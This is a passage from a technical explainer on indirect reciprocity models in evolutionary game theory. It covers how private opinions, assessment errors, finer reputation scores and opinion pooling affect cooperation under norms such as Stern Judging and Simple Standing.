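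Weak selection is easy to confuse with a separation of time scales because it produces one in some other models. *Weak Selection and the Separation of Eco-evo Time Scales using Perturbation Analysis* treats populations whose total size can change quickly, while the mix of types changes slowly because birth and death rates differ little between types. In a reputation model with a very large population, weak selection likewise slows changes in strategy frequencies. But individual players can still switch often, and a player who has just switched still has the reputation earned with the old strategy.

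Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2016), in *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates*, used simulations to test the separation of time scales and the assumption that new strategies are rare. The simulations had 50 players, β = 1 and all error rates at 0.01, and let all four strategies coexist. With probability μ, a player picked a strategy at random instead of copying someone. Cooperation levels stayed much the same over a wide range of μ but began to change clearly above about μ = 0.002.

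Frequent random choices increased cooperation under Scoring and Simple Standing because they kept moving the population away from AllD. They slightly reduced cooperation under Shunning and Stern Judging by disrupting populations of discriminators. Stern Judging still produced the most cooperation overall.

As μ approaches 1, cooperation approaches one half under every rule. In a population with equal numbers of all four strategies, everyone meets the same mixture of good and bad recipients. Disc players help good recipients and pDisc players help bad ones, so together they help in half their encounters, whatever the value of g. AllC and AllD players together also help in half. The rules therefore differ at β = 0 only because new strategies are rare, so that each strategy occupies a whole population by itself and its reputations form there.

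To relax the separation of time scales, the simulations let each donation produce a new verdict only with probability τ. Each player donates about 400 times between reconsiderations of their strategy, so at τ = 0.01 they receive about four verdicts in that time. The effects of μ remained the same at that value. Four verdicts are enough to bring discriminators' reputations close to their long-run values under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but under Scoring they would need about 14 to get halfway.

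## When each person keeps a private opinion of everyone else

So far, everyone has accepted Cleo's verdict on Ada. Suppose instead that everyone sees what Ada does and judges her separately. They all follow the same assessment rule, but each applies it using their own opinion of the recipient. If Cleo thinks Ben is good and Dan thinks he is bad, they can judge Ada's treatment of Ben differently even if neither makes a mistake.

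With private opinions, the list of N reputations becomes an N × N table, with a row for each observer and a column for each player being judged. A population of 50 has 2,500 entries. An encounter updates only the donor's column, but observers can now disagree about the donor. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes how disagreements multiply, because people who disagree about one player also interpret that player's later encounters differently.

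### Patterns that freeze without errors

Write σ_od = +1 if observer o approves of player d, and −1 if not. A discriminator d helps recipient r exactly when σ_dr = +1. For Stern Judging, Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024), in *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*, write the update as

new σ_od = σ_or × σ_dr.

An observer therefore approves of a donor exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient.

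A table of opinions is absorbing if this formula reproduces every entry. When the donor is her own observer, the product is +1, so everyone approves of themselves. When the recipient is the observer, the formula then implies that approval is mutual. Any two players whom Ada approves of must approve of each other, and so must any two whom she disapproves of. Therefore, either everyone approves of everyone, or the population is split into two camps, each of which approves only of its own members. The same patterns appear in social psychology in Fritz Heider's balance theory, in which the enemy of an enemy is a friend.

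Each of the other N − 1 players is either in Ada's camp or in the other one, so there are 2^(N−1) absorbing patterns, including universal approval. That gives 4 patterns for three players and more than 500 trillion for 50. Under public assessment, the same discriminators have only one absorbing state, all-good.

Other rules have different absorbing states. The rows for L4, L7 and L8 follow Bae and colleagues' work, and the first two rows come from applying the same test to populations of at least three discriminators.

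| Rule | Opinion tables that never change without errors |
|---|---|
| Simple Standing (L3) | Universal approval |
| Scoring, Shunning | Universal approval; universal disapproval |
| Stern Judging (L6), L4 | Universal approval; every division into two hostile camps |
| L7, L8 | Every division into hostile groups, from one group of everybody to N groups of one |

Under Simple Standing, two camps dissolve even without errors. When Ada helps a member of her own camp, the other camp sees her help someone it considers bad, which still earns her a good reputation under Simple Standing. After that one act, everyone considers her good.

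### Failed help does not dissolve the camps

Under Stern Judging, implementation errors alone can't change who belongs to which camp. Suppose Ada means to help a member of her own camp and fails. Her camp considers the recipient good and condemns her for refusing, while the other camp considers the recipient bad and approves. The next time she acts as donor without an error, both camps return to their earlier opinions of her.

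The members of each camp still judge every act alike, so nobody ends up at odds with their own side. The original division lasts forever, however often donors fail to help. A population that starts with universal approval behaves as though assessment were public.

An error can move someone between camps only if it makes one observer disagree with the rest of their camp. Assessment errors do this because observers make them independently. They can also turn any table of opinions into any other, so the long-run distribution is again unique.

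### One misjudgment moves at most one person

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all approve of one another, and Ben then wrongly marks Ada as bad. If Ada next helps Cleo, Ben sees her help someone he approves of and changes his mind, so all three approve of one another again.

But Ben may meet Ada as a donor first. He refuses her, and both Ada and Cleo mark him as bad. When Cleo later meets Ben, she refuses him. Ben approves of himself, so he marks Cleo as bad too. The table is frozen again, with Ada and Cleo in one camp and Ben in the other.

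Bae and colleagues proved that, under Stern Judging, one misjudgment can never make anyone except the misjudger change camps. They sorted the other players into four blocks, according to their camp and the misjudger's opinion of them. Players in the same block have the same relations with everyone else, so tracing the misjudger and one player from each block covers a population of any size. Every sequence of opinion updates ended either in the original pattern or in one where the misjudger had changed camps.

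Most misjudgments have no lasting effect. Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025) calculated in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* that if all N players approve of one another, a misjudgment leaves the misjudger isolated with probability 1/N. An isolated player who then wrongly approves of somebody is readmitted with probability 1/N as well.

The equality comes from a symmetry in the update formula, which still holds if we pick one player and reverse every opinion they hold of others and every opinion others hold of them. Every route by which a player leaves a camp therefore has an equally probable mirror image by which the player returns. Single errors connect all the patterns, and each connection is equally likely in both directions, so all 2^(N−1) patterns have the same long-run probability as errors become vanishingly rare. The proof assumes that nobody misjudges themselves.

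With three players, everyone then approves of everyone a quarter of the time. Under public assessment, three discriminators with equally rare errors would nearly always all be good. With 50 players and private opinions, universal approval has a probability below one in 500 trillion, and the smaller camp has at least 20 members 88% of the time. This is because far more patterns are nearly even than lopsided, not because anything pulls the population towards an even split. Any two players are in the same camp half the time, so discriminators help in only half of their encounters.

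A single error is enough to leave a frozen pattern, but moving between distant patterns takes many. A population of 50 needs at least 25 misjudgments to get from universal approval to an even split, and at least as many to get back.

### Changing one verdict: L4

L4 differs from Stern Judging only in that a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. The two norms have the same frozen patterns because no good donor helps a bad recipient while everyone's opinions follow camp lines. But an error can create such a case, and its consequences are then very different under the two norms.

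Suppose the population has two camps that disapprove of each other, and Ada mistakenly approves of Ben, who belongs to the other camp. When she meets him, she helps him. Ben's camp sees a bad donor help a good recipient and now approves of her. Under Stern Judging her own camp would turn against her, but under L4 it keeps its good opinion, so both camps now approve of her. When Ben's friend Dan helps Ada, her camp sees a bad donor help a good recipient and approves of Dan as well. Approval can spread this way until everyone approves of everyone else.

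A single error can therefore turn two camps of any size into universal approval, but a single error under universal approval can create at most one outcast. When there is one outcast, that player's mistaken approval of somebody can lead to universal approval. Bae and colleagues divided the probability that such an error does so by the probability that a mistaken disapproval under universal approval creates an outcast. The ratio is 15 for N = 4, 82 for N = 5 and 517 for N = 6, and it grows at least roughly as fast as a factorial. Under Stern Judging it is always 1.

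At N = 4, their formulas give probabilities of 63% and 4%, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Yet universal approval holds only 61% of the time in a population of four, at an assessment error of 0.0001. The ratio compares what happens after two particular errors, and these are not equally common. Under universal approval, any of the 12 opinions that players hold about one another can go wrong in the required way, while in the outcast pattern only the outcast's own three opinions can. Counting only these two routes, the advantage is therefore closer to four to one. Other errors can also turn the outcast pattern into two pairs. Even so, 61% is far above the 12.5% that Stern Judging gives for four players.

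This hardly matters in larger populations. When Bae and colleagues started simulations from random opinions, with no further errors, populations of well over ten players nearly always reached universal approval under L4. Under Stern Judging, they split into two camps whose difference in size, as a share of the population, shrank as 1/√N with population size N.

### Many factions under L8, one group under L7

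Under L8, unlike Stern Judging, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so the enemy of an enemy can remain an enemy. The 2025 paper proves that a table is frozen under L8 exactly when the population consists of any number of groups that approve only of their own members. L8 has 15 frozen tables for four players and 115,975 for ten, compared with 8 and 512 under Stern Judging. In one of the L8 tables, every player is a group of one. This is the private counterpart of the all-bad state that L7 and L8 have under public assessment.

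Under L8, a person who misjudges someone may return to their group, join another group or end up alone. The larger their group, the less likely they are to leave it permanently. If a member of a group of m wrongly condemns another member, the person who made the error ends up alone with probability 1/m.

Bae and colleagues followed these moves through two billion errors in each of a thousand simulated populations. In the long run, one giant group coexisted with many small ones. They separately calculated that, among 100 players, the giant group would have about 50 members. They compare this pattern with the distribution of seats in the German, British and Spanish parliaments, where large parties coexist with small ones. The comparison is loose, because people who simply befriend others like themselves would also form such groups, as the researchers acknowledge.

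Under L7, as under L4, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. This rule distinguishes L7 from L8, and L4 from Stern Judging. One error can then merge two whole groups, and in simulations with many more than ten players, the population ended with everyone approving of everyone. In both pairs of norms, how this donor is judged therefore determines whether the population unites or stays divided.

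### When errors arrive before opinions settle

These results assume that a population returns to a frozen pattern before the next error. With 50 players, each encounter produces 50 verdicts, so at e2 = 0.01 one verdict is wrong every two encounters on average. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) notes that recovery from a single disagreement can take on the order of N log N encounters, or about 200 for 50 players. The error rate would have to be well below 0.0001 for the population to settle between errors.

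In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) treat the opposite case, a large population with a fixed error rate. They follow each player's approval, meaning the share of the population that thinks the player is good, instead of the whole table. They derive how approval is distributed among discriminators and check the result against simulations of 500 players with e1 = e2 = 0.1. In their model, donors also help by accident as often as they accidentally fail to help.

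The next table uses their formulas at these error rates. The last column gives the share of good players if the same population had public reputations.

| Rule | How approval is distributed | Average, private | Average, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 71% of players near 0.90, 13% near 0.18, 10% near 0.76, the rest in between | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Stern Judging | Everyone near 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
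| Scoring | Half of players near 0.90, half near 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shunning | 80% of players near 0.10, 14% near 0.18, the rest higher but below 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Scoring does as well with private opinions as with public ones because observers ignore the recipient when they judge a donor. They may disagree about Ada after one of her acts, but this doesn't affect how they judge the next donor who meets her. Scoring averages one half here, instead of the 0.10 found earlier, because of the accidental help.

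Under Simple Standing, helping also ends disagreements about the donor, since observers approve of the help whatever they think of the recipient. But a donor who refuses a widely approved recipient, by accident or because of a private misjudgment, loses the approval of nearly everyone. So although every act that counts as good under Stern Judging also counts as good under Simple Standing, some players under Simple Standing have less approval than any player under Stern Judging.

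### Why Stern Judging leaves everyone at one half

Suppose a share p of observers approves of the recipient. If the donor helps, those who approve of the recipient should approve of the donor, and the others should not. With assessment errors, the donor's new approval is

p(1 − e2) + (1 − p)e2 = 1/2 + (1 − 2e2)(p − 1/2).

If the donor refuses, the two groups of observers swap verdicts, and the new approval is

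1/2 − (1 − 2e2)(p − 1/2).

Either way, the donor's approval ends up closer to one half than the recipient's was, with the distance multiplied by 1 − 2e2. The distance shrinks again with each later donor, so in a large population everybody's approval converges to one half. The value of e2 affects only how fast this happens, and implementation errors have no effect.

When the error rate e2 is 0.01 and donors always act as they intend, a large population in which everyone starts out approving of everyone else falls to helping in 75% of encounters after about 18 donor turns per player. If e2 is ten times smaller, the decline takes about ten times as long.

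In Bae and colleagues' two camps, as with random opinions, about half the population approves of each player, and the typical deviation from one half is about 1/(2√N). We therefore can't tell from an approval of one half whether the population has split into camps or opinions are random. The difference is that in camps, people who agree about one player also agree about all the others.

### The leading eight fall into three types

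Fujimoto and Ohtsuki later extended the method to rules that use the donor's own reputation. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), they tested each norm against rare AllC and AllD players, mostly with e1 = 0.03.

| Norms | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare | Resistance to AllC and AllD |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | 97%, the most that e1 allows | Narrow: AllC invades if b/c is too high |
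| L2, L5 | About 80% | Wider, because AllC players lose approval |
| L6 | 50% | AllD always invades |
| L8 | Below 50% | AllD invades unless b/c exceeds about 5 to 10 |

Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, observers approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient. If everyone thinks Ada is good and she helps Ben, observers who disagree about Ben still agree about her, so the disagreement doesn't spread. Under L2 and L5, observers who think Ben is bad will now think Ada is bad too. But once they do, they approve of her helping anybody, which eventually stops the disagreement from spreading. L6 and L8 lack both safeguards because observers disapprove of helping a bad recipient whether the donor is good or bad.

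The ordering is nearly the same in the model from *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024), where opinions and acts of help can take any value between 0 and 1. If everyone starts with random opinions, the average settles at 1 under L1, L3 and L4, 0.65 under L2, 0.62 under L5, 0.5 under L6 and 0 under L8. Under L7, any value can persist when everyone holds the same opinion of everyone else, so the model alone doesn't determine the long-run level.

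### Which norms resist invasion

Under public assessment, Glynatsi and colleagues found the same stability threshold for Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Private opinions separate the two completely.

Stern Judging fails because discriminators can't recognise defectors. The reputations of AllD players converge to one half like everyone else's, so they receive as much help as discriminators but never give any. With b = 5, c = 1 and no implementation errors, discriminators earn (5 − 1)/2 = 2 per round and a rare defector earns 2.5.

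*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) compares all 16 second-order rules. Everyone in the model is a discriminator, but newcomers judge others by a different rule. With e1 = 0, only three rules can resist all 15 rivals. Under one, players judge everybody bad, so there is no cooperation. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range of conditions, and when errors are rare, the fraction of encounters in which its players help is only about e2. Simple Standing is stable with a cooperation rate of about 1 − 2e2, or 98% at e2 = 0.01.

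At e2 = 0.1, Simple Standing is stable if b/c = 3, but Scoring can invade if b/c is 1.1 or less, and a rule that approves of everybody can invade if b/c is 20 or more. The stable range of b/c widens as errors become rarer.

The study of the leading eight gives a much lower upper limit because of a small modelling choice. When errors are very rare and e1 = 0, AllC can invade L1, L3, L4 and L7 once b/c exceeds 2. Residents refuse a share 2e2 of recipients, which saves them 2e2 × c per round. But they sometimes refuse people whom everybody else approves of, which lowers their own approval to 1 − 2e2. AllC players never refuse anyone, so they keep an approval of 1 − e2 and receive help worth e2 × b more. This gain exceeds the residents' saving when b > 2c.

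Newcomers who approve of everybody differ slightly from AllC players because they misapply their own rule at rate e2. They therefore also refuse some well-liked recipients, so the approval they receive is about as low as the residents' and nothing offsets the extra help they give. With b = 5, c = 1 and rare errors, Simple Standing can thus resist these newcomers but not AllC players, who ignore opinions altogether and have a small advantage of about 0.03 per round at e2 = 0.01.

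### Why simulations look worse

Before these calculations, *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) had simulated the evolution of the leading eight with private opinions. Most failed to evolve, and the rest could not sustain full cooperation.

Schmid and colleagues (2023) report a baseline of this kind, in which each norm competes with AllC and AllD in a population of 50. They use b = 5, c = 1 and a selection strength of 1. Observers miss 10% of encounters and misread 5% of the acts they see. Only L2 becomes common, averaging 89% of the population. L3 to L6 hardly evolve, and L8 produces no cooperation.

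Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict over Simple Standing to different criteria. They tested only evolutionary stability, whereas in the simulations a norm must also take over from defectors. Taking over is hard under L3 to L6, where about half of defectors look good even with public reputations. The simulations also use a benefit well above 2c, where AllC players have the advantage and allow defectors to invade.

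When opinions are private, a norm must therefore stop disagreements from spreading and keep defectors from earning approval by refusing to help one another. Among the leading eight, only L1 and L7 have rules that serve both purposes. Under these norms, a good donor can help a bad recipient without penalty, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad. In the baseline of Schmid and colleagues, they were also the only two norms whose users had good opinions of one another more than 80% of the time, but neither became as common as L2.

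### Finer scores

Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with a scale from −5 to 5. An observer raises a donor's score by one after an approved act, lowers it by one after a condemned act, and treats anyone at 0 or above as good. A single misreading then rarely changes how an observer treats someone, because most cooperators are several points above the threshold.

With the same 5% rate of misreading, this makes a large difference for some norms.

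| Norm | Two labels | Scores from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L7 | Much less common than L2 | Over 80% of the population; almost 90% cooperation |
| L2 | 89% of the population | Over 80% of the population; almost 90% cooperation |
| L8 | No cooperation | Almost 70% of the population |
| L3, L4, L5, L6 | Hardly evolve | Defectors still dominate |

When observers misread 10% of acts, cooperation stays above 80% under L1, L2 and L7, and above 50% under L8. Finer scores also shorten recovery from a single disagreement, with the number of encounters needed to restore agreement growing in proportion to N instead of N log N.

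The bottom row shows a limit of this remedy. Finer scores give users of L3 to L6 good opinions of one another, but these norms still approve of bad donors who refuse to help bad recipients, so they remain poor at identifying defectors. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a successful norm must not be "gullible" in this way. L4, which Bae and colleagues propose as a cure for the two camps of Stern Judging, has this weakness. It would unite a population that already cooperates, but it seems unlikely to start cooperation among defectors.

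The four successful norms do best with an intermediate number of reputation levels, though going from two labels to three scores cuts L2's share of the population from 89% to 46%. A long scale protects good reputations from mistakes, but it also means defectors take longer to identify.

It can also make the outcome depend on history for a long time. In a population with equal numbers of L8, AllC and AllD players, Schmid and colleagues found two very stable configurations. L8 players approved of one another in both, but they approved of the AllC players in one and condemned them in the other.

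### Pooled opinions

People can also reduce disagreement by talking. In the model of Mun and colleagues, everyone periodically replaces their opinion of each player with a weighted average of their own opinion, with weight θ, and the whole population's average opinion, with weight 1 − θ. Each round multiplies every difference from the population's average by θ, so at θ = 0 all disagreement disappears after one round.

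Pooling opinions doesn't change their average. For example, Mun and colleagues start a simulation with 50 players who use Simple Standing, and lower a random fifth of all opinions from 1 to 0.9, which makes the average 0.98. Pooling spreads this error evenly, but only the norm can bring the average back to 1.

Pooling therefore speeds up recovery under norms that would recover anyway, but it doesn't rescue the others. Only L1, L3, L4 and L7 keep cooperation stable against errors, the same four as without pooling. Stern Judging still fails, which is surprising because it does so well with public reputations. The reason lies in what people share. If everyone has the same opinion m of everyone else, the model's formula for Stern Judging turns it into

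m² + (1 − m)².

This is the chance that two people agree if each independently approves with probability m. At m = 0.9 it is 0.82, so the average keeps falling towards one half. A public label of good or bad would make the donor and the observers agree completely about the recipient, but a shared average of 0.9 doesn't. A community using Stern Judging would therefore need to settle on one verdict about each person, as it does when everyone accepts Cleo's verdict.

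Pooling also has a drawback. Without it, newcomers whose assessment rule differs slightly from L1, L3 or L4 earn less than the residents whenever b > c. With full pooling, a few newcomers barely affect the average opinion and act on the same opinions as everyone else, so they earn the same as the residents. Selection then no longer acts against small changes to the assessment rule, and these changes can accumulate by chance. Newcomers who help slightly less than the action rule prescribes still earn less than the residents whenever b > c.
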